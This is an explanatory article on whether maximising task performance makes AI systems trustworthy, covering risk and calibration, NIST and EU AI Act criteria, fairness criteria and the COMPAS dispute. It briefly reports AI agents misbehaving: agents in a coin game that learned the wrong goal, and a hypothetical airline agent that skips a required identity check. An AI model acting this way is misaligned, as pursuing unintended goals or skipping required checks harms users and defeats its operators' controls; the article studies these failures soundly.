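# Is maximising task performance enough to make AI systems trustworthy?

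## What do "task performance" and "trustworthy AI" mean?

Task performance is how well an AI system's outputs score on its task, averaged over inputs. For a system that reads X-rays, it may be the share of images it labels correctly, and for a language-model agent, it may be the share of assignments it completes. Trustworthy AI is a broader term that regulators, standards bodies and researchers use for systems that people have good reason to rely on. They usually define it by a list of criteria, including fairness, robustness, transparency and safety.

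Developers mostly train AI systems for performance and compare them by it. The computer scientist Jeannette Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, describes accuracy as the gold standard of the machine-learning community. If systems with the best possible performance also met the other criteria for trustworthiness, making AI trustworthy would largely be a matter of making it better at its tasks. Otherwise, somebody would have to specify, test and pay for the remaining criteria separately. Which is true depends a good deal on what the terms mean, including "enough".

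### Performance as a risk to minimise

Statisticians usually measure performance by its opposite, the average badness of a system's outputs, which they call risk:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

The system f is a rule that takes an input x, such as a patient's record, a photograph or a written request, and returns an output f(x). The loss ℓ(f(x), y) is a number for how bad that output is when the correct answer is y. The average loss, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], is taken over all pairs of inputs and correct answers, with each pair weighted by how often it comes up in real use. That mix of pairs is called the true input distribution. Maximising task performance means looking for the f with the smallest R(f).

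The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the risk is then just the error rate. Other losses reflect different judgements about what matters. Suppose a hospital counts a missed disease as 10 and a false alarm as 1. A system that minimises this loss should raise the alarm whenever the chance of disease exceeds one in eleven, where the expected loss from not raising it (10 × 1/11) equals the expected loss from raising it (1 × 10/11). Under the simple error rate, the threshold would be one in two. The best system differs even though the patients and data are the same, so "the best-performing system" has no definite meaning until somebody has chosen the loss.

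Developers also have to choose what counts as a correct answer. A biopsy may settle whether an X-ray showed a tumour, but an essay or a piece of software has no single right version, so developers use a grader's score or a set of automatic tests instead. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, defines accuracy as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true", and the second category is broad enough to include these substitutes.

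The average can hide where the errors fall. A system that errs on 5% of all inputs may err on 3% of inputs from nine-tenths of its users and 23% of inputs from the rest. It has the same risk as a system that errs on 5% of each user's inputs.

Nobody can compute R(f) exactly, because it covers inputs that have not arrived yet, so developers estimate it by averaging the loss over a test set. If the test cases are drawn at random from the true input distribution, the estimate is good and its uncertainty is easy to calculate. For example, an error rate of 10% on 1,000 cases has a margin of error of about two percentage points. If the cases come from a different distribution, adding more of them does not fix the estimate. NIST therefore wants developers to pair every accuracy figure with a test set that represents the expected conditions of use. Wing points out that this can be circular, because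 any description of data the system has not yet seen rests on assumptions, and these may well be the same assumptions used to build the model.

### The perfect predictor and the best achievable one

A perfect predictor has an error rate of zero, but many tasks do not permit one. Suppose that 100 patients have identical records and that 80 of them have a certain disease. A system that sees only the record cannot tell which patients are ill. It errs on 20 patients if it always answers "disease", on 80 if it always answers "healthy", and on an average of 32 if it answers "disease" at random in 80% of cases. No rule that uses only this record can average fewer than 20 errors, so always answering "disease" is optimal. Textbooks call such a predictor Bayes-optimal, meaning that it has the lowest risk possible given the available information.

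The 20 errors remain because the available information is limited. A larger model or a million more records of the same kind would not reduce them, but a new blood test might. Suppose the test divides the hundred patients into a group of 75, of whom 74 have the disease, and a group of 25, of whom 6 do. The best rule now answers "disease" for the first group and "healthy" for the second, making only 7 errors. "As good as possible" therefore always means as good as possible with certain inputs, and somebody chooses those inputs before any minimising begins.

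Excess risk is the difference between a system's risk and that of the best achievable predictor. Without the blood test, the best predictor errs on 20 of the hundred patients, so a system that errs on 25 has an excess risk of five percentage points, and better training can remove only those five. We know the lowest achievable risk in the hospital example because we were given the true frequencies. For most real tasks nobody knows it, so a system whose accuracy has stalled at 90% may have reached the limit or may be nine points short of it.

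Arguments about performance often confuse the best achievable predictor with a perfect one. The best achievable predictor still makes mistakes that affect particular people, so a system can do its task as well as possible and still wrong someone.

### Calibration, base rates and distribution shift

Many systems return a probability instead of a single answer. Such a system is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, of the patients it gives an 80% chance of disease, about 80% have the disease. A calibrated system may still be unable to tell one patient from another, because a system that gives every patient the average rate of disease is also calibrated.

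The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true. Interpreting any accuracy figure requires knowing the base rate. If 1% of people have a disease, a system that always answers "healthy" is right 99% of the time but detects no cases of the disease.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used to train or test a system and those it receives in use. A model developed at one hospital may receive data from older patients or a different make of scanner at another. Its risk at the second hospital is a separate quantity that the original test did not measure.

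### The usual criteria for trustworthy AI

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2021) lists these requirements with their component factors. A high level of accuracy is one of five factors under technical robustness and safety, along with resilience to attack, a fallback plan, reliability and reproducibility.

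NIST also has seven characteristics, but divides them differently. The first is that a system is "valid and reliable", which covers accuracy and robustness. The other six are safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, including the management of harmful bias. NIST defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. It defines robustness as maintaining the level of performance across a variety of circumstances, including uses that nobody initially anticipated. NIST adds that accuracy and robustness can be in tension.

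Of all its characteristics NIST gives "valid and reliable" the most weight. It draws this one as the base on which the others stand and calls it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. It does not call it a sufficient one. Accurate but opaque systems are on NIST's list of undesirable kinds, along with highly secure but unfair ones, and NIST holds that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. (The framework dates from 2023, and NIST is now revising it.)

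Wing's list is the longest. Six of its properties come from two decades of work on trustworthy computing: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI she adds accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability or explainability, and the ethical collection and use of data, and she leaves the list open. By accuracy she means how well a system does on new data, which is close to what R(f) measures. She expects trade-offs, such as accepting somewhat lower accuracy in return for a fairer model.

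So accuracy is one of thirteen properties in one list and part of a single heading in the other two. The count alone doesn't show that accuracy is a minor part of trustworthiness, because properties with separate names can be correlated, as height and shoe size are, and Wing describes hers as overlapping. A defender of performance could accept all three lists and still argue that a system good enough at its task would meet most of their criteria.

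Some criteria on the lists concern matters that never enter the formula. If two companies' systems give the same output for every input, their risk is the same on the same input distribution. But one company may have obtained its training data with consent and kept full records, while the other did neither. Accountability, the ethics of data collection and much of privacy fall outside the formula in this way. Fairness, robustness and safety are harder to classify because they depend largely on a system's outputs, which are what the loss scores.

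### What European law asks of high-risk systems

The European Union has turned part of this vocabulary into legal duties. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and aims to foster trustworthy AI, according to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the Act makes some of the ethical principles it mentions binding for high-risk systems. "Risk" here means danger in the everyday sense, not R(f). The Commission's examples of high-risk uses include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assesses whether someone may have a loan.

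*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It sets no figure and does not require the highest achievable accuracy. Providers must declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also guard against tampering with the training data and against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. For systems that keep learning after release, they must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

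The European Commission's text of *Article 10* requires the data sets for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must take account of the particular geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. In terms of the risk formula, the data must resemble the true input distribution. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against those they find. This duty goes beyond resemblance, because data that accurately represent a setting can also reflect its discrimination.

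The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the circumstances that could lower a system's accuracy and, when appropriate, how it performs for specific groups. Its text of *Article 14* requires that people can oversee the system while it runs, which includes understanding its limits, disregarding or reversing its output, and halting it with a stop button or something similar. One purpose of this oversight is to deal with dangers that persist after a provider has met the other requirements, including Article 15's requirement for appropriate accuracy, so the legislators evidently did not expect such accuracy to remove every danger.

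None of these four duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI within products covered by the EU safety legislation in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

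The stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. According to the implementation timeline for the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. It is therefore still largely undecided how much accuracy counts as "appropriate" for, say, an exam-scoring system.

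### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude that a person holds. Jacovi and colleagues start from a common definition in sociology, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. Trust therefore requires some risk. For AI, they define trust more specifically as the belief that a system will keep to a certain contract, which may be explicit or implicit. One possible contract is that the system will be correct, and each of the seven European requirements could supply another. A person may trust a system under one contract but not under another.

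Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system, which is trustworthy if it can actually keep the contract. People may trust a system that fails them or refuse to trust one that would have served them well. Jacovi and colleagues therefore distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust.

Reliance means acting on a system's output, and it does not require trust. A caseworker whose employer obliges her to follow a risk score relies on it even if she thinks it worthless, and so, in a way, does the applicant whose case she decides. A doctor may also trust a diagnostic program without ever needing to use it. Article 14 of the AI Act addresses reliance when it requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too heavily. High usage figures are therefore evidence of reliance but only indirect evidence of trust,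 and they are even weaker evidence that a system deserves either.

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate how performance bears on warranted trust by comparing two systems that answer a yes-or-no question, each right exactly half the time. One guesses at random. The other is right more often on some kinds of input than on others, and an explanation reveals the pattern. Users have more reason to trust the second system on the inputs it handles well, although the two have the same accuracy. They conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether users can see what distinguishes the correct cases from the incorrect ones, and is not the same as trust in its general performance.

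This case counts only partly against performance. If the second system is right on 90% of one half of the inputs and 10% of the other half, anyone who knows the pattern can reverse its answers on the bad half and be right 90% of the time throughout. The system is therefore far from the best achievable predictor, and a developer who kept minimising risk would have removed the pattern that made it informative. Jacovi and colleagues also note that calibrated probabilities can serve the same purpose as the explanation, by showing which answers are doubtful. Some loss functions reward calibration. If the loss is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none), the forecast with the lowest risk for the hundred identical patients is 80%, the true frequency of disease among them. With such a loss, better performance would itself give users part of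 what they need to know when to trust the system.

### Three readings of "sufficient"

The claim that good performance is enough to make an AI system trustworthy can mean at least three things, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

On the strictest reading, the best possible task performance guarantees trustworthiness, meaning that any system with the lowest possible risk would logically have to be fair, robust and so on. A proof can establish this claim, and a single counterexample can refute it, however contrived. The answer may also depend on the predictor, because a guarantee that holds for the perfect predictor need not hold for the best achievable one, let alone for a system with a small excess risk.

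A more modest claim is that improving performance usually causes the other criteria to improve in practice, so that as developers lower the risk of their systems, the systems also become fairer, more robust or safer. Because this claim describes a tendency, one accurate but unfair model does not refute it. Testing it requires comparing many models, ideally trained with the same method, and the tendency may hold for some criteria but not others.

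A high performance score may also give a buyer or regulator good reason to believe that a system meets the other criteria, even if performance doesn't cause it to meet them. For instance, a careful engineering team might produce both high accuracy and good security, so a high accuracy score would predict good security. The strength of this evidence depends on how often systems that don't meet the other criteria also score well. Suppose half of all systems on a market are robust, and 90% of the robust systems and 80% of the others pass a certain performance test. A pass then raises the probability that a system is robust from 50% to about 53%. If only 10% of the others passed, a pass would raise the probability to 90%.

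## What would follow if a system performed perfectly, or almost perfectly?

Suppose a system gives the right answer to every input it will ever receive in use. Its error rate is then zero for every group of users, and it succeeds every time a task is repeated. It can also be perfectly calibrated by reporting full confidence in every answer. This is the strongest case for treating performance as sufficient, since equal treatment, consistency and calibration all seem to follow from accuracy.

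Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raise this argument as an objection to their own work in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which measures the reliability of language-model agents separately from their accuracy. They accept the argument for perfect accuracy. A classifier that is always right, for example, must be perfectly fair, because errors in any group would bring its accuracy below 100%. But they call the argument "correct at the limit but practically vacuous". Agents were still far from perfect on realistic benchmarks when the paper was written, and they expect this to last because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Below 100%, accuracy doesn't determine how a system fails. One agent may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which developers can identify and guard against, while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks each time.

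Their own measure of consistency shows how much it can vary at a given accuracy. For each task they take the success rate q over repeated runs, compute (2q − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on any given task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. An agent with 60% accuracy can score as little as 0.04, if it succeeds 60% of the time on every task, or as much as 1. At 90% accuracy the lowest possible score is 0.64, and at 99% it is 0.96. So "vacuous" is too strong for consistency, which accuracy comes close to guaranteeing well before it reaches 100%. Other properties are not tied to accuracy in this way, and some do not follow even from perfect performance.

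### What a perfect predictor guarantees

A system that made no errors would have equal error rates across groups, both overall and for each kind of error. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a criterion called equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It requires a lender to approve the same share of each group among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would default. A perfect predictor always meets this criterion because it approves all of the repayers and none of the defaulters in every group. The criterion also becomes easier to meet as a predictor becomes more accurate. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Elzayn and Goldin derived an equation linking accuracy and fairness for models that are calibrated over the whole population. A weighted total of miscalibration within groups and error imbalance between groups equals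 the mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups' outcomes are distributed. The total therefore shrinks to zero as the error does, and they conclude that accuracy and fairness are best seen as complements.

A perfect predictor can also be calibrated. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that it can give a score of 1 to everyone who has the predicted outcome and 0 to everyone else, which makes it calibrated in each group and equally accurate for each. They prove that an imperfect predictor can do both only if the groups have equal base rates. But a system that is always right and always reports 70% confidence is badly calibrated, so the system must also report its certainty. If the loss is computed from the reported probability, that system does not have zero risk and so is not performing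 perfectly.

A system that always succeeds is consistent in its outcomes, but not necessarily in how it reaches them. Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. They describe a data-analysis agent that might use 1,000 tokens (units of text) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request, and an agent that always succeeds could do the same. It could also break rules. In another of their examples, an airline's agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check. Whether that counts as a success depends on the loss someone chose.

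### What a perfect predictor leaves open

Demographic parity, or equal selection rates, requires a system to approve the same share of each group. A perfect predictor of loan repayment approves exactly the people who would repay, so its approval rate in each group equals the group's base rate, the share who would repay. If 60% of one group and 40% of another would repay, it approves 60% and 40%. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that a group's approval rate can differ from its base rate by no more than the group's error rate. In this example, a lender that approves equal shares of both groups must therefore have error rates that add up to at least 20 percentage points, such as 10% in each.

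People disagree about whether the gap is unfair. Hardt and colleagues argue that a predictor matching the actual outcome "can hardly be considered discriminatory", and object that equal selection rates would permit a lender to choose qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that equal selection rates are sometimes a central goal and sometimes a legal requirement. When they are required, a perfectly accurate system violates the requirement whenever base rates differ.

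Zero risk also doesn't determine what a system does on inputs outside the true distribution, because those inputs carry no weight in the average. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward on every training level, so the researchers could not have told from training scores which goal the agents had learned. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that this can happen even when the designers have specified the right goal.

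A defender of performance can reply that if an agent meets levels with a moved coin, those levels belong to its true input distribution, so the agent was never perfect. This is true by definition, but it doesn't help a developer who has to decide before release and can test only on inputs that somebody has thought to collect.

High performance may even contribute to privacy problems. Text and image data contain many rare kinds of input, some of which may appear only once in a training set. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that on such long-tailed data a learning algorithm has to memorise the labels of training examples to come close to the best achievable accuracy. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) describes prediction problems in which every reasonably accurate training algorithm must encode in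 its model nearly all the information about many of its training examples, which can include sensitive data such as medical records.

These theorems concern learning from limited data. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) cites evidence that models can eventually forget specific examples when given more data. A perfect rule that a person wrote, such as a program for adding numbers, would contain nobody's data. Perfect accuracy is therefore compatible with either good or very poor privacy.

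The same holds for transparency, since a short list of readable rules and a network with billions of parameters can give the same outputs. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that transparency matters less than people think, since doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. On this view, people need evidence about how a system behaves, which they can collect by running it without looking inside. Shen does not conclude that a good score on one task is enough, because it may be weak evidence about other things people want from the system, such as fairness.

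### How much error can a small group bear?

For the properties that do follow from perfection, the practical question is how quickly the guarantee weakens as errors appear. Let ε be a system's overall error rate, and take any slice of its inputs, such as the requests in one language or the patients of one age, that makes up a share p of the total. Zhao and Gordon write the overall error as a weighted average:

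ε = p × (error in the slice) + (1 − p) × (error elsewhere)

If a system's overall error rate is ε, its error rate for a group that makes up a share p of the population is at most ε/p, because the group cannot contain more mistakes than the whole population. The rate reaches that level when all the mistakes fall within the group. A system with 99% accuracy may therefore be wrong half the time for a group that makes up 2% of the population, since 0.01/0.02 = 0.5.

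The highest error rate that a slice can have, given the overall accuracy, is as follows:

| Overall accuracy | Slice of 50% | Slice of 10% | Slice of 2% | Slice of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 99.99% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

At 99% overall accuracy, large groups are fairly safe, but a group that makes up one in two hundred people has no guarantee. To guarantee that group an error rate of at most 2% from overall accuracy alone, a developer would need 99.99% accuracy.

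Some slice of the inputs always reaches the limit. If a system errs on 1% of inputs, anyone can collect those inputs afterwards, add an equal number that the system handled correctly, and obtain a 2% slice with a 50% error rate. Such a slice may be arbitrary and matter to nobody. The limit becomes alarming when mistakes cluster in a slice that people can recognise, and the overall score doesn't show whether this has happened.

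Developers can directly measure how errors cluster. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) describes a method that estimates a model's average loss in the worst-served group, given a set of attributes and a minimum group size α, expressed as a share of the population. Users don't need to list the groups in advance, which is useful because the worst-served people often belong to a combination of groups. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Li, Namkoong and Xia found marked differences in error between groups defined by age and race together, which checking one attribute at a time can miss. The method still depends on the chosen attributes, so it can't detect clusters along an attribute that wasn't recorded.

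### How much error can a change in the inputs cause?

A similar bound covers distribution shift. Suppose that no kind of input becomes more than B times as common as it was, and that the correct answer to each input stays the same. Write L(x) = 1 if the system is wrong on input x and 0 if it is right. Then

new error = Σ P_new(x) L(x) ≤ Σ B × P_old(x) L(x) = Bε

where P_old(x) and P_new(x) are the probabilities of input x before and after the change. Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, derive the bound in this way. If a hospital's system errs on 1% of scans, and scans from a portable machine rise from 4% to 12% of the total while the mix within each type stays the same, then B is 3 and the error rate is at most 3%. With B = 100 the guarantee is gone. The bound for slices is a special case, because looking only at a slice of share p makes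 each input in it 1/p times as common and removes the rest.

For a perfect predictor, ε is zero, so Bε is zero for any finite B. The predictor therefore stays perfect however the mix of familiar inputs changes, which is a form of robustness. No finite B covers new kinds of input, because they had probability zero before. Pagnoni and colleagues note that learning can be impossible when the old and new inputs do not overlap.

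The coin game shows how much a small overlap between training and test levels can matter. The original training included no levels with a randomly placed coin, so even perfect performance in training would not have guaranteed good performance on such levels. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 2% of levels. If the coin is then placed randomly in every new level, such levels are 50 times as common as in training, so an agent that missed the coin on one training level in a thousand could miss it on at most 5% of the new ones. In the experiment, random placement in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour.

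The other condition, that correct answers stay the same, can fail without a visible change in the inputs. When an airline changes its refund policy, customers may send the same requests as before, but an agent that was always right begins to give wrong answers.

### Why the best achievable predictor can have unequal errors

All these guarantees assume a small ε, but on many tasks even the best achievable predictor has a large one. Its errors may also be more frequent for some groups than for others. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts. Bias arises when the model is too inflexible to fit the group, variance comes from which training examples the developer happened to have, and noise is the variation in outcomes that the inputs don't explain. The best achievable predictor has no bias or variance, but it still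 has noise, so its error rates differ between groups if the noise does.

In the hospital example, the best predictor errs on 20% of the hundred patients with identical records. Suppose the records in a second group of identical patients are more informative, and 95% of these patients have the disease, so the best predictor errs on 5%. Chen and colleagues prove that a developer can close this gap of 15 percentage points only by obtaining more information or by making less accurate predictions than the records allow. The developer could, for example, reverse the answer for one in six patients in the second group, but this would raise their error to 20% without helping anyone in the first. The blood test described earlier is a better solution because it cuts the first group's error from 20% to 7%, which narrows the gap to two points and makes the system more accurate. On real tasks, developers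 usually don't know the lowest achievable error, so they may be unable to tell whether a gap like this is avoidable.

Some researchers would call the optimal predictor trustworthy. *U-Trustworthy Models* (Vashistha and Farahi, 2024) defines a model as trustworthy for a class of decisions if no other model achieves a higher expected utility on any of them. The best achievable predictor automatically meets this definition, so optimal performance is enough, but largely because the definition equates the two. The paper also proves that a model can qualify while stating wrong probabilities, as long as it ranks cases in the right order, because a user can still set the threshold that leads to the best decisions. However, the correct ranking doesn't help a patient who reads "30%" when the true chance is 80%.

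## Does the most accurate model treat groups fairly?

When an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a score of 80% from the most accurate model usually means an 80% chance in both groups. But among people with the same outcome, the two groups usually receive different scores on average. Much of the dispute about algorithmic fairness since 2016 is about which of these facts matters more.

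### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Suppose a model uses each person's features X to compute a score f(X) between 0 and 1. Let Y be 1 if the predicted outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and let A be the person's group. Most statistical criteria of fairness are versions of three conditions, where ⟂ means "is statistically independent of".

Independence, f(X) ⟂ A, requires scores to have the same distribution in every group. For yes-or-no decisions, this is demographic parity, or equal selection rates. Separation, f(X) ⟂ A | Y, requires the same distribution across groups only among people with the same outcome. For example, scores for people who would repay a loan must have the same distribution in every group. For yes-or-no decisions, this is equalized odds.

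Sufficiency, Y ⟂ A | f(X), requires the outcome to be equally common in every group among people with the same score. Once the score is known, group membership adds no information about the outcome. Group calibration is slightly stronger, because the frequency of the outcome must also match the score: P(Y = 1 | f(X) = r, A = a) = r for every score r and group a. A model whose scores are ten percentage points too high for everybody can satisfy sufficiency but not calibration.

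A small example shows how a model can meet one fairness criterion and fail another. A lender scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, on their chance of repaying, and approves those who score above 0.5. Every score is either 0.8 or 0.2, and both scores are calibrated in both groups. Half of group A scores 0.8, but only a fifth of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
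| Score 0.8: would repay / would default | 40 / 10 | 16 / 4 |
| Score 0.2: would repay / would default | 10 / 40 | 16 / 64 |
| Base rate of repayment | 50% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate (good borrowers approved) | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate (defaulters approved) | 20% | 5.9% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, and it meets sufficiency and calibration exactly. It violates independence because it approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B. It also violates separation because the lender rejects 50% of the good borrowers in group B and 20% of those in group A. If the scores predicted crime instead of repayment, and a high score led to detention, the same numbers would disadvantage group A, since 20% of its harmless members would be jailed, compared with 5.9% in group B.

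### Why lower risk brings calibration

Developers usually train a model to minimise its average loss, without any instruction about groups. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, worked out which criteria such a model will meet anyway. They define the calibration gap as the average distance between people's scores and the actual frequency of the outcome among members of their group with the same score. The sufficiency gap is the average distance between that frequency and the frequency among everyone with the same score. They prove that neither gap can exceed

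4√(excess risk / κ)

where κ is a constant that depends on the loss function. For squared loss, (score − outcome)², κ is 1.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for squared loss. The ideal score gives each person the true frequency of the outcome among people with the same features and the same group, so it is calibrated in every group. A model's excess risk over this score equals the average squared distance between the two. The average distance is at most the square root of the excess risk, so a model with an excess risk of 0.0001 is on average at most 0.01 away from the ideal score, which is too close for it to be badly calibrated.

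An excess risk of 0.0001 therefore limits both gaps to 0.04. An excess risk of 0.01 limits them only to 0.4, which guarantees very little on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor of 4 is larger than it needs to be. Under squared loss, the calibration gap is at most √(excess risk), or 0.1 in the second case, because the calibration error among people with the same group and score averages differences in both directions, which partly cancel. The square root, however, cannot be removed. Liu and colleagues construct problems in which the excess risk shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of training examples n grows, while the gaps shrink only in proportion to 1/√n. A developer who wants to halve the guaranteed limit on the gaps must cut the excess risk to a quarter.

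For a single group that makes up a share p of the population, the limit is 2√(excess risk / (p × κ)). With an excess risk of 0.0001, the limit is 0.03 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.2 for one that makes up 1%. Small groups have weaker guarantees for the same reason that their error rate can reach ε/p.

The theorem also depends on an ideal score that uses group membership, which the model may not have. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 without taking gender into account. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. If the true rates were exactly 50% and 60% among equal numbers of women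 and men who were otherwise identical, the best score that ignores gender would be 55%. That is five points too high for every woman and five too low for every man, and more data of the same kind would not change it. So the best achievable predictor is calibrated by group only if its inputs include the group or already contain the predictive information the group would add. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women and men for this reason.

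Missing group labels often do little harm, because other features carry much of the same information. Liu and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They used the Adult data set, which has 14 features for 48,842 people. The model's scores were close to calibrated by race and by gender. Removing the group variable made calibration only slightly worse, and the two groups' confidence intervals still overlapped in every tenth of the score range. The scores were also roughly calibrated for groups not singled out in training, including combinations of race and gender.

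Since excess risk is unknown for most real tasks, Liu and colleagues varied factors that should affect it. Both the loss and the sufficiency gap fell with more training examples and rose with fewer features or tighter restrictions on the model. On data about 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, the sufficiency gap for race also fell as the training set grew, but the gap for gender stayed at about 0.03. The estimates from this data are noisier because the data set is much smaller.

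### Why lower risk does not bring equal error rates

The same argument works against separation. If the ideal score violates it, a model close to the ideal score must violate it too. Liu and colleagues define the separation gap by comparing the average score of people with a given outcome in each group with the average for everyone with that outcome, and prove that

separation gap ≥ C × Q − 2√(excess risk / κ)

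Q is the average distance between the groups' base rates and the overall base rate. C is the share of the variation in outcomes that the features and the group leave unexplained. If the base rates are equal or the outcome is fully predictable, the product C × Q is zero and the bound does not guarantee a violation.

Suppose the lender's scores are the best its data allow. The overall repayment rate is 41%, and each group is nine points away from it, so Q is 0.09. About two-thirds of the variation in repayment remains unexplained, so C × Q, which equals the separation gap of the lender's model, is about 0.06. Any other model for these applicants with an excess risk of 0.0001 under squared loss must have a gap of at least 0.04. At an excess risk of 0.001, the bound falls below zero, so a somewhat worse model could meet separation. The corresponding limit for independence is Q − 2√(excess risk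 / κ). It doesn't include the factor C, so even perfect prediction doesn't remove the violation.

Better training on the same features brings a model closer to the ideal score, so its separation gap approaches that score's gap. More informative features, like the hospital's blood test, lower C and can reduce the ideal score's gap. In experiments on both data sets, more training examples did not reduce the separation gap, which settled at about 0.05 for race in Broward County.

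### The COMPAS dispute

The Broward County data come from an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compared COMPAS scores with what defendants did in the following two years. The predictions were right for 59% of white defendants and 63% of black defendants, but the kinds of error differed. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who reoffended, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low-risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

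Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups, a criterion called predictive parity. Other researchers found that the scores were also well calibrated by race. So ProPublica was complaining about a failure of separation, while its critics were pointing to versions of sufficiency.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right about the numbers. For any yes-or-no prediction, let p be the base rate, PPV the share of positive predictions that prove correct, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then

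FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people with base rate p, there are pN(1 − FNR) true positives. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal unless the predictions are perfect.

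In Chouldechova's version of the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The first factor, p/(1 − p), is therefore 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. Even if the two groups had equal PPV and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a higher threshold for "high risk" than the one ProPublica used, which some critics thought was too low.

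The imbalance has consequences if courts act on the ratings. Chouldechova considers a hypothetical policy that adds 12 months to the sentence of everyone rated high-risk. With ProPublica's error rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants.

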